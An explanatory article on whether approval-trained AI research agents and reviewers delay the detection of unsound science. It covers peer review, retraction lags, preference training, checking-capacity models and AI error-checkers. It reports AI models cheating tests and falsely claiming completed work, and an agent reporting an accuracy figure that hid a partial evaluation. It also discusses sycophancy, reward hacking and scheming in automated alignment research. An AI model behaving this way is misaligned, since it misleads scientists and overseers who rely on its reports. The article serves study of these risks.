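# AI research assistants and reviewers trained for approval, and the delay in detecting unsound science

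## How research claims are checked, and how language models are trained on approval

Scientists use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to search the literature, analyse data and draft papers. An AI research agent carries out several steps of a project, such as running the experiments and then writing the paper. An AI reviewer is a language model that produces a review or a score for a manuscript. In a recent survey, more than half of the researchers said they used AI tools while reviewing (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). Developers train many of these models on approval, for instance on which of two answers a person preferred. People can approve of a false claim, and finding out whether a scientific claim is true usually takes much longer than judging an answer. Researchers disagree about whether wrong findings go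 uncorrected for longer when scientists use tools trained this way.

### What a peer reviewer does

Most papers go through peer review before publication. An editor or conference chair sends the manuscript to a few specialists, usually unpaid, who write comments and recommend acceptance or rejection, often with numerical scores. According to *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025), evaluation typically takes several months, and a paper that is repeatedly rejected and revised may take years to appear. Computer science conferences work to a fixed calendar and return scores in weeks or a few months.

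Peer reviewers mostly have only a paper's text to go on. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, they assess quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality includes whether the work is technically sound and whether the evidence supports the claims (NeurIPS, 2026). Even for a theory paper, where everything needed to check the argument is on the page, the guidelines say that reviewers are "not expected to verify every line" of it.

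A paper's artifacts are the code, data, logs and intermediate results that produced its numbers. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload their code so that reviewers can assess the work better. In the guidelines for its Evaluations & Datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that they need not read the supplementary material, and advises those who run submitted code to isolate it from the rest of their machine. Reviewers can therefore rerun an experiment, but this is not ordinarily part of their job.

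Reviewers seem to check roughly what venues require. In a small interview study from one field, *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US*, most participants with reviewing experience did not ask for code or data where the venue did not require them. One said, "if the conference is not asking then why should I ask to share?" *Subconscious value influences on science* states that reviewers in research generally do not usually examine original data or protocols, and so have trouble detecting fabricated or falsified data. Reviewers do consider whether a result would hold up if someone repeated the study, but they judge this by reading the paper. The checklist in *From novice to expert*, a guide for new reviewers, includes whether the methods as presented would allow a replication. A few venues do more. Aczel and colleagues mention the IEEE Supercomputing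 conference, where volunteers test whether submitted results can be repeated and award badges to those that can.

Review of this kind catches some errors and misses many. Aczel and colleagues cite work on psychology journals that found 18% of statistical results were reported incorrectly in papers that had already passed review. Reviewers also often disagree. A meta-analysis of 45 studies found an average correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. A reviewer's score is therefore a noisy measure even of what specialists in general would think of a paper, and their opinion may itself be wrong.

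### How unsound findings come to light

Most decisive checking happens after publication, if at all. Another group may repeat the experiment and fail to get the result. Someone may reanalyse the original data. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, and two colleagues did this with the spreadsheet behind Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's influential 2010 paper on public debt and economic growth. They found, among other problems, that a formula left out several countries. Critics also search published papers for duplicated images, impossible numbers or signs of fabricated data, and report what they find to the journal.

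*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) describes several ways the journal can then respond. A correction repairs a minor flaw. A retraction warns readers not to rely on the paper because of serious error or misconduct such as plagiarism, and the text normally stays online, marked as retracted. Removal takes the text down. Some publishers also issue an expression of concern while they investigate.

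The detection lag is the time between a finding's publication and the point at which its unsoundness is established. Nobody records that second date systematically, so researchers use the date of retraction instead. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent figure, a median lag from publication to retraction of about two years in the most recent decade (95% confidence interval, one to three years). The study covers more than 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021, about 31,000 of them retracted. It stops at 2021 because journals had not yet had time to retract the bad papers among later ones.

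Some retractions take much longer than the median of two years. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, the median was 18 months, but 18% of the retracted articles had stood for more than five years. These slow cases pull the mean above the median. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) gives a mean of 918 days, about two and a half years, for 15,461 retracted articles published from 2012 to 2021. The delay also varies widely by publisher. Oppenlaender found medians from 41 days at the engineering society IEEE to 1,568 days, more than four years, at PLoS. Some of that variation reflects differences between fields, but a good part of it probably comes from how publishers handle cases rather than how fast scientists notice mistakes.

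Retraction is also an imperfect stand-in for detection, because a journal may act long after critics have made their case. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes a set of clinical trials under suspicion that other researchers had cited more than 10,000 times. Citations to them peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, and an editorial notice, when one came, had little effect on the citation rate. Some retractions have no bearing on whether the finding was true. Plagiarism is among the reasons for 31% of the retractions that Oppenlaender counted, and a plagiarised result may be sound.

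The bigger problem is that all these figures cover only errors that somebody found, so "about two years" is best read as the typical delay for those errors. Suppose a field publishes a hundred unsound papers, critics expose ten of them after about two years, and nobody looks hard at the other ninety. The median lag is two years, although the typical unsound paper in that field is never exposed. *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, on ear, nose and throat medicine, similarly acknowledges that it could not count papers that journals will investigate and retract in future. Nobody knows how many unsound papers go unfound, but retractions are rare. Venturini and colleagues put the share of 2021 papers that journals had retracted at 0.12%, and they cite surveys in which roughly 2% of scientists admit to serious misconduct. The first percentage counts papers and the second counts people, so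 they do not yield an estimate of the missing cases, but they make it hard to believe that journals retract most of the papers that deserve it.

### How developers train a model on approval

A language model starts out by learning to continue text, from billions of examples. That alone does not make it a useful assistant, so developers go on to adjust it with preference training, which moves the model towards outputs that people, or a model imitating them, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline it goes like this:

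1. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a request to summarise the evidence for a treatment, and samples two or more different answers.
2. A human annotator compares the answers and marks the better one. Annotators work to criteria, and Verma names accuracy and safety among them.
3. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to a large collection of these choices. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, that predicts approval.
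4. The developer trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty that stops it from drifting too far from where it began.

The third step usually rests on a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities agree as well as possible with the choices people made. If the two answers score the same, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by 1, it predicts that about 73% of comparisons will go to A, and if A leads by 2, about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters. The number has no fixed zero and no unit, and it measures nothing except how likely people are to choose one answer over another.

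Whether an answer is true can affect this procedure only through the second step. An annotator who knows that an answer is wrong, or looks it up, will choose the other one. But if only a failed replication would expose the error, the annotator cannot detect it and chooses based on other differences between the two answers.

The same method works with reviewers in place of annotators. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes CycleResearcher, a 2025 system in which one model learns to mimic the scores that human reviewers give to papers. Its score then serves as the reward for a second model, which writes manuscripts, so the writing model learns to obtain the approval that a reviewer would give. The survey also describes Remor, which trains a model to write reviews and rewards it for criticism, relevance and suggestions that the recipient can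 act on. These are sensible criteria, but a review could meet all of them and still miss an error that invalidates the paper.

Developers also train models on checkable outcomes, where a test determines the reward instead of a person's opinion. For example, a model writes a program and earns a reward if the program passes a set of tests. Mathematics problems with known answers and formal proofs that software can verify are used in the same way. Developers of current models generally use both kinds of training. Software can check in seconds whether code runs or a formal proof is valid, but no such test exists for whether a drug works or whether a survey result would hold in another country.

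Each kind of training has a characteristic way of going wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or give in to the person it is talking to, even when this makes its answers less accurate. Suppose a scientist asks a model to check an analysis, and the model correctly points out that some patients appear in both the treatment and control groups. The scientist replies, without new evidence, that a senior colleague approved the design, and the model withdraws its objection. The scientist may well rate the second answer higher than the first.

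Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used for training or grading without achieving what the measure stands for. For example, an AI research agent told to improve a classifier's accuracy on held-out test cases might copy those cases into the training data. This would raise the measured accuracy without making the classifier better on new cases. The value of training on checkable outcomes therefore depends on how reliable the check is. Sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking when the measure is approval and the goal is a correct answer.

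### Two clocks

An approval signal is any measure of whether a user, rater or reviewer liked an output. A claim is valid if it is true and its evidence supports it. Approval signals arrive much sooner than evidence about validity. A user clicks a rating within seconds, and an annotator compares two answers in minutes. When the AI conference AAAI added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers submitted for its 2026 meeting, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them all in under 24 hours, Verma reports. Human reviewers take weeks or months. When a paper is retracted, evidence that its claim was unsound has typically taken about two years to emerge, and in a fair number of cases more than five. For an unknown share of unsound claims, that evidence never emerges. A developer who wanted to reward a model for validity would therefore have to wait for verdicts on papers that an earlier generation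 of models had helped write.

Some people conclude from this mismatch that tools trained on approval favour claims that look fluent, confident and novel whether or not they are true, so wrong findings get past readers more easily and stand for longer. Others expect wrong findings to be caught sooner, because AI systems can check statistics, code and citations in far more papers than human reviewers can. Still others think the tools matter less than the rewards scientists get for publishing and the number of submissions, which together produce more claims than a field can decisively check in a given time (its verification capacity).

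## The case that approval-trained tools lengthen the delay

People who expect longer delays have mostly written about one part of the argument each. Joined together, and roughly in their terms, it has five premises:

1. Developers train research tools on approval, and authors keep the drafts that win it.
2. Where decisive checks are slow, approval and validity come apart.
3. Training and selection then favour claims that look fluent, confident and novel, whether or not they are true.
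4. AI reviewers share this bias and let the claims through.
5. Nothing else catches the false ones sooner.

The conclusion that false claims stand for longer follows only if every premise holds. Almost all of the premises are empirical. The exception, that approval and validity can differ where checks are slow, is close to a matter of logic, though how much they differ in practice has to be measured.

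### What the premises rest on

Few people dispute that developers train models on approval, though they also train them on checkable outcomes and rarely publish the proportions. *PseudoBench* (2026), a benchmark on AI research agents and pseudoscience, points out that developers optimise models for completing tasks, following instructions and being harmless, and that these aims do not amount to scientific rigour. Selection can have a similar effect without any training. For example, an author can ask an agent for ten drafts, have an AI reviewer score them and submit the highest-scoring one. On a larger scale, *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes citations and benchmarks as the "scoring functions" of science.

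The claim that this training makes errors more persuasive is more contentious. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training on human feedback concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in a batch of papers and reviewers would notice 80 of them. If training removes 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20, only 30 mistakes remain, but the share that reviewers miss rises from a fifth to two thirds.

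In this example the average mistake takes longer to find because the easy ones are gone, but there are no more hidden mistakes than before, and the papers are better overall. A longer average lag is therefore compatible with a more reliable literature, and people who argue about the lag do not always separate the two. The literature gets worse only if the volume of papers grows or training creates hidden mistakes, for instance by teaching a model to word a shaky result so that the reader stops asking questions. Bowkis and colleagues expect both more papers and more hidden mistakes created by training.

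Supporters of this argument also point to errors that AI research agents have already made. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation of The AI Scientist, an agent Sakana AI released in 2024. Five of the agent's twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of its seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The evaluation doesn't cover later agents, and it doesn't show that training for approval caused the errors, since an agent that was simply bad at programming could have made the same mistakes.

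I would expect "novel" to be the first word to go from the third premise.

Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers tended to select the proposals they had rated as more novel. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that the company has since replaced, did not. An author who revises a paper to satisfy an AI reviewer may therefore end up with a cautious paper that answers every familiar objection.

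An AI reviewer might let a false claim through for two reasons. The first is that it has learned human reviewers' habits. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) points out that human scores come from people who are short of time and rely on signs of quality that are quick to check, so a model that learns to match those scores also learns their blind spots. The second is that the reviewer sees too little. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), current AI reviewers work mainly from the written paper and could not tell if an author had invented every ablation study (an experiment that removes one component of a method to see what it contributed). This second problem doesn't come from training on approval and would mislead an unbiased reviewer too. It is also easier to fix, by giving the reviewer the code and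 data.

The broadest premise is that nothing else catches false claims sooner. It is also the hardest to establish, because it covers replication, reanalysis and every automated checker that might be built. Its supporters argue mainly from the relative effort of writing and checking. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes plausible papers and reviews as getting easier to produce, which leaves checking as the bottleneck. *The Age of AI Agents* gives the example of a biology lab whose AI suggests 10,000 variants of a compound. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, also places the failure where nobody independently checks whether a claim is sound. *PseudoBench* adds that later AI-written work can cite unsound AI output as evidence, so a false claim gathers apparent support before anyone checks it. This argument would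 be much weaker if checking became easier as quickly as writing.

### A model of scarce checking

You and colleagues put the part about scarce checking into mathematics. They start from how much checking a field would need, compared with how much it can do:

pressure = claim rate × cost per check / capacity

The cost is the effort a check takes divided by how decisive it is, on a scale up to 1. A check that takes 10 hours and has a decisiveness of 0.5 therefore counts as 20 hours. Suppose that a conference receives 1,000 claims a year, that a decisive check of each costs 20 hours, and that its reviewers have 5,000 hours to give. The pressure is 1,000 × 20 / 5,000 = 4. The share of claims that reviewers check is then

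q = min(1, 1/pressure)

or a quarter in this case. If AI drafting doubled the number of claims, the share would fall to an eighth. If a tool cut the cost of a check to 5 hours, the original 1,000 claims would all get one.

Each paper has a true value T and receives a score S. A reviewer who checks the paper gives it a score equal to T. A reviewer who doesn't check goes by appearances and gives T + Δ, where Δ is an error that averages zero across papers and has no connection with T. You and colleagues combine the two cases as S = T + (1 − q)Δ, and then work out how closely scores follow truth. Because Δ is independent of T, the covariance of S and T is just the variance of T, while the variance of S is the variance of T plus (1 − q)² times the variance of Δ. Dividing in the usual way gives the correlation:

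correlation of score with truth = (1 + (1 − q)² r)^(−1/2)

Here r is the variance of Δ divided by the variance of T, which compares the noise in papers' apparent quality with the real differences between them. With r = 1, the correlation is 0.89 at a pressure of 2 and 0.80 at a pressure of 4. Raising r to 4 at a pressure of 4 lowers the correlation to 0.55.

Noise can rise relative to truth in two ways. In a mature field, the real differences between papers shrink, and if their spread halves, r quadruples. Authors can also add noise by trying many variants and reporting the best. You et al. consider a case where most attempts gain little and a few gain a lot. With a tail exponent of 3, making eight times as many attempts roughly doubles the typical best result, even though the method has not improved. AI tools reduce the effort each attempt takes, so better tools could plausibly make scores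 noisier.

The second half of the model concerns authors. An author divides one unit of effort between making the work true, e, and making it look good, 1 − e, and maximises

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

The function f is the return on effort put into truth, which rises with effort but more and more slowly, and γ is the return per unit of effort put into polish when nobody checks. At the author's best split, a little more effort brings the same return whether it goes to truth or polish, so f′(e) = (1 − q)γ. If (1 − q)γ is at least f′(0), even the first bit of effort brings at least as much return from polish as from truth, so the author puts no effort into truth.

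Suppose f(e) = 2e − e², so that f′(0) = 2. If a quarter of claims are checked (q = 0.25) and γ = 1, the author puts 0.625 of their effort into truth. If AI writing tools raise γ to 3, then (1 − q)γ = 2.25, which exceeds 2, and effort on truth falls to zero. Checking half the claims would raise it to 0.25.

The condition for collapse does not include r, so a field whose scores still follow the truth closely may be about to lose the incentive that made them do so. You and colleagues conclude that a venue's prestige reflects low pressure in the past and offers no protection against a flood of AI-generated claims. They also call the collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if capacity stays fixed while the number of claims and the ease of mimicry grow exponentially. But growth in the number of claims cannot cause collapse alone, because 1 − q never exceeds 1. As long as γ stays below f′(0), authors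 keep some effort on truth even in a field that checks nothing. The conclusion therefore depends on how much AI tools raise the return on polish, which the paper does not estimate.

There is also a problem with the formula for the correlation. In words, the assumption is that reviewers check a paper with probability q and otherwise judge it by appearances. Read literally, a share 1 − q of papers then carries the whole error Δ and the rest carry none, which makes the variance of the error (1 − q) times the variance of Δ. You and colleagues instead shrink the error on every paper by the factor 1 − q, which is how they get the square. The literal reading gives lower correlations:

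| Pressure | r | Share checked | Correlation using (1 − q)² | Correlation using (1 − q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Both versions point in the same direction, and they match exactly when reviewers check everything or nothing, so the slip does little to weaken the argument.

The assumption that checks are perfect matters more. In the model, a field that checks every claim reaches a correlation of 1, however noisy its other signals are. But real checks miss things, as when rerunning the code confirms a number without showing that the number supports the claim. If the variance of the noise in checks were a quarter of the true variance between papers, a field that checked everything would reach a correlation of only 0.89.

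The model's main limitation on the question of delay is that it describes which papers a venue selects, but not how long an unsound one goes undetected. Estimating the delay would require adding the rate at which later readers catch unsound published papers. If those readers draw on the same limited checking capacity, more claims mean fewer checks on each and a longer delay. If they have other resources or new tools, the delay could shorten even while selection at the conference gets worse. So the model supports the idea that scarce checking lets in more unsound work, but leaves open whether that work takes longer to find.

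You and colleagues say that a field with high pressure and noisy signals whose scores still follow the truth would count against their argument. To estimate r, they suggest that an auditor rerun a sample of published experiments. The spread of the audited results estimates true variation, and the spread of the gaps between reported and audited results estimates noise. They propose building AI that runs such checks and so adds capacity, which would make AI tools part of the solution.

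### Research on AI safety

AI safety researchers made a version of this argument before anyone used chatbots to write papers. *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop preference training, contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure. His first example contrasts persuading him of something with helping him work out what is true. Persuasion can be improved by trial and error, by trying many messages and seeing which work. Machine learning makes this search much more powerful, and Christiano expects it to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal. He thinks people will repair their measures for a while, until the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, and that there may be no definite point when everyone recognises that things have gone wrong. Christiano was writing about companies, police forces and legislatures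 and offered no data, but his account applies easily to a scientific literature in which nobody ever establishes the errors.

The same difficulty is acute in AI safety research. Colleagues can say within weeks whether a paper on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) convinces them, but nobody will know whether its method works on a far more capable system until somebody builds one. AI companies nevertheless expect to hand much of this work to AI. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, they fear that human researchers could not keep up with systems that improve themselves. In the article, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, speaks of humanity getting "left in the dust".

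The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error rate on a test. Much of the rest resembles ordinary empirical science, where people argue about interpretation but new experiments limit the disagreement. Conceptual research, such as a case that a collection of test results adds up to safety, cannot be tested this way when it has to be judged, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith considers the human record at this poor, citing lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics. He worries most about AI producing work that plays to its evaluators' biases in this kind of research. He also describes a failure he calls cluelessness, in which evaluators cannot tell what to make of the output at all.

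Bowkis and colleagues apply the worry to an overall assessment of how likely the next AI system is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the AI agents doing the research are not scheming. Researchers cannot release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to interpret the results. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a test file scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

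Shared assumptions also make it harder to add up evidence. Suppose ten papers each present evidence that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Agents that share weights and training data are more likely than a mixed group of human researchers to share such assumptions, and reviewers may not know which ones.

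Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields, later work corrects such errors. Physicists believed for decades in the luminiferous ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, before they gave it up. But a developer uses a safety assessment as soon as it is finished to decide whether to release the system, so even a detection lag that is short by the standards of science could be too long, because the harm can come before anyone finds the mistake. Carlsmith makes the same comparison with research on making AI more capable. If an error in that research ruins a training run, the company can try again, but it might not be able to if the case for a system's safety is flawed.

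The evidence Bowkis and colleagues offer about current models is suggestive at best. They cite Anthropic's finding from April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Both companies have since released newer models, which these figures don't cover. The developers could measure the cheating because they had made the tasks impossible. The behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks, which is a reason for concern about research that is hard to check, but this evidence doesn't measure errors in such research.

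Anthropic (2026) has replied to this argument on its Alignment Science Blog. In August it described automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8, each working on one alignment failure at a time. The agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains a target model for about half an hour and repeats this to raise its score on safety benchmarks. Anthropic considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works, so there is no fallible human judge to mislead. This removes the pressure to persuade a reader, but the agent is still under pressure to score well on a benchmark that is itself a substitute for safety, and someone still has to judge whether a higher score means a safer system. The reply is strongest for research that Carlsmith describes as improving a number, and does little to answer the argument for conceptual research.

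Carlsmith is nonetheless cautiously optimistic, because experiments on AI models run at computer speed and companies have commercial reasons to work out how to evaluate AI work in every field. He would automate the empirical research first and use it to improve how the rest is evaluated. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people who missed the mistakes to find them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related test on research problems solved after the AI's training data ends. Both tests need questions with known answers. To judge the safety of a system more capable than any that exists, researchers would have to assume that success on those questions carries over, and Bowkis and colleagues regard that as an unsolved problem.

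## The case that AI checking shortens the delay

People who expect AI checking to shorten the delay can accept that AI tools may well write persuasive errors and that reviewers may well let them through. They reject the opposing argument's last premise, that nothing else catches false claims sooner. Few specialists look for errors in published work, and they tend to start late, with papers that are already prominent or under suspicion. A language model can read every paper on the day it appears and reread old papers that no specialist has a reason to reopen. If it has the code and data, it can also run the analysis again.

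Supporters of AI checking also point out that developers train current models on checkable outcomes, not only for approval. A model that has learned to work out why a program fails its tests has practised something close to checking a paper. To test how far this practice carries over, researchers have begun planting errors in papers and counting how many a model finds.

A mathematical model by Liu and colleagues gives a further reason to check every paper instead of a sample. In the model, authors choose between exploratory work and work aimed at acceptance, while reviewers choose between assessing with care and judging by surface signs. With the paper's illustrative numbers, authors do better with work aimed at acceptance whenever more than a quarter of reviews go by surface signs. A venue that carefully audits more than three quarters of its submissions therefore removes that advantage,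 whatever the remaining reviewers do. Auditing a smaller share can keep a careful venue careful, but may not change one where superficial reviewing is already normal. Few venues could find the people to audit three quarters of their submissions by hand, but AI checkers might manage it if their checks are careful enough.

### Errors in papers that passed review

*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports that the language models of the time struggled to identify errors in manuscripts reliably on SPOT, a benchmark that Son and colleagues released in 2025.

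Later that year, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *To Err Is Human*, using a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers published since 2018 by the AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps or a table that contradicts the text. A second copy rechecks the list, drops any it classes as false alarms, and marks as potentially substantive those that might change a result or mislead a typical reader. Both copies are prompted to ignore novelty, writing and experimental design. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and cost less than $0.50 per paper. It flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers.

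One of the flagged papers, from ICLR 2021, claimed to prove that a certain kind of neural network never gives two different graphs the same summary. The network computes new values for a graph's nodes, then pools the old and new values of its end nodes into one unordered collection. The checker flagged a step in the proof, and Bianchi and colleagues then showed that the theorem itself is false. For example, one graph could have two unconnected nodes with values 0 and 2, and another could have two nodes with values 1 and 3. If the network's update swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, which the theorem's conditions allow, the first graph's values become 1 and 3, and the second's become 0 and 2. Pooling the old and new values gives 0, 1, 2, 3 for both graphs, so they get the same summary.

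In a paper from ICLR 2020, one faulty step invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. That paper and one other had passed peer review and been in the literature for more than four years. Using AI models to search old papers for errors could raise the average recorded lag between publication and detection, because each old error they find is recorded with a long lag.

Bianchi and colleagues measured their checker's precision, the share of its flags that are right, and its recall, the share of all mistakes that it finds. To measure precision, they examined all 316 flags in 60 papers that each had at least one potentially substantive flag, and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). Many of the false alarms arose when software converted the PDF to text. In one paper the conversion lost a square root, so the checker flagged an error rate that was correct in the original. Better document reading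 should remove such alarms.

To measure recall, the checker's developers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% of them. It found 66.7% of the mistakes in mathematics and 55.9% of those in the prose. The developers chose the mistakes and judged the flags themselves, so independent raters might arrive at lower figures.

Most of the mistakes were minor. Humans judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be substantive, and the checker had marked 62 of those 86 as serious. An editor who read only the flags marked serious would have missed the other 24.

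Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran a similar test on newer models in another field, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy for the models, so he made the errors subtler, often by deleting something a careful reader would need, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main outcome. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors at about $0.30 per paper, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found 52. Both companies have since released newer models, which these runs don't cover. Litvak also cites Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and found 71.6% of them with their best configuration.

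Running the same model three times found no more errors, but pooling the findings of all the systems raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion. Without that statement, the authors could have reported their results selectively.

Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add reports from Refine.ink, a commercial AI checker, to their journals' submission process. Errors caught at that stage can be corrected before publication, which avoids the delay. In his test, Refine.ink found 57 errors, including some that the general-purpose models missed, at about $50 per paper.

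Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it caught. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error probably point to real flaws in the original papers, but somebody has to read about 50 comments per paper to find out which ones do. He also warns that planted errors may not resemble the ones scientists make, so the kinds AI misses could be the common and important ones.

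*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI criticisms are right. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some by the papers' human reviewers and some by AI reviewers built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. On a combined measure of whether a criticism was correct, significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while each paper's top-rated human reviewer averaged 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but their correct ones were more often significant, and no human had raised about a quarter of their points. Their most common mistakes were misunderstanding a subfield's conventions, losing track of long papers with many files, and treating a minor issue as a serious one.

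The scientists spent 469 hours on the ratings, or nearly ten minutes per criticism. At that pace, checking the roughly 11,650 flags from the GPT-5 checker's sweep of AI papers would take more than 1,800 hours, and a flag that needs a counterexample would take longer. Bianchi and colleagues examined fewer than 3% of the flags. The sweep has therefore shortened the detection lag for a few papers and left many unconfirmed flags on the rest.

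Kim and colleagues also found that two AI reviewers raised the same points much more often than two humans did (21% against 3%). This is consistent with Litvak's gains from pooling, since an overlap of a fifth still leaves plenty for another model to add. But it suggests that each additional AI reviewer will add less, and that a panel of them may share blind spots that a mixed group of people would not.

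### Reviewers trained to collect evidence

At least two systems from 2026 go part of the way towards the AI auditors that You and colleagues propose, which would produce evidence instead of predicting human scores.

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trains a small model to keep a log of claims, open questions and notes while it reads a paper. At each step the model chooses which section, table or equation to look at next and updates the log. For example, if the introduction claims that a method works across many domains, the model logs the claim as unverified, checks the experiments, and records the gap if they cover only one domain. Every strength or weakness in the final review has to cite log entries. In a human audit, the cited entries supported 98.3% of the review points, but only 87.2% of the cited entries were faithful to the manuscript.

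Fang and colleagues then tested the reviewer on papers into which other researchers had inserted logical errors. It found only 27% of the errors, though the best alternative found 21%. A larger model might find more, since theirs has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

The reward that trained ProReviewer still contains approval signals. Part of it comes from another language model's rating of the review, and part depends on how close the overall score is to the human average:

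reward for the score = 1 − |model's score − human average| / 9

on a scale from 1 to 10. Suppose three human reviewers miss a fatal flaw and give a paper an average of 6. If the AI reviewer also gives it a 6, this part of the reward is 1. If it finds the flaw and gives the paper a 2, it gets 0.56. The evidence log may pull the model towards finding the flaw, but this term penalises it for acting on what it found.

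Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, left numerical ratings out of the training data because the published scores reflect reviewers' opinions after discussion with the authors, while the first-round reviews were written before it. Their AI reviewer must search an index of about 593,000 computer science papers, and training compares its citations with the record of what it retrieved, which discourages invented references. But the reward also rises when the review resembles what human experts wrote about the same paper, so the system still learns partly by imitation.

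Su and colleagues also cut the appendix from every paper, because conferences don't require reviewers to read it. In both theory papers that the GPT-5 checker found to be flawed, the faulty step was in the appendix, so InternReviewer would not have received it.

### What the manuscript leaves out

A checker that reads the whole paper can still miss anything the authors didn't write down. Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters for papers by AI research agents. They invented a classification task, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes, and gave it to two agents from 2025, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Because the task was new, the agents' models could not have memorised results for it, and the researchers controlled the data completely.

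In one experiment, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah flipped 30% of the labels, which capped the expected accuracy of an honest method at about 70%. Their 2025 preprint describes an Agent Laboratory run that reported 71%. The code showed that the agent had evaluated its method on only part of the data, but the agent's paper did not disclose this. A reviewer with only that paper would see a believable number and have no reason to question it.

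Luo and colleagues then assembled examples of flawed and sound runs in equal numbers. The flaws were of five kinds:

- choosing unsuitable benchmarks
- letting test data leak into training
- misusing metrics
- reporting only what did best on the test data
- changing the dataset without saying so

Some of the flaws had occurred on their own, and the researchers introduced others by altering normal runs. An AI auditor then judged whether each run was flawed. It was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, where guessing would give 50%, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the agent's logs and code. The gap was somewhat smaller but still large in the preprint, which gave 51% and 74%.

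Luo and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.42 from manuscripts alone and 0.81 with the full record. On an evenly split set, these scores and the accuracies imply that the auditor caught roughly a third of the flaws from manuscripts alone and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound runs. With the full record, it caught nearly four fifths of the flaws and wrongly flagged about one in six sound runs.

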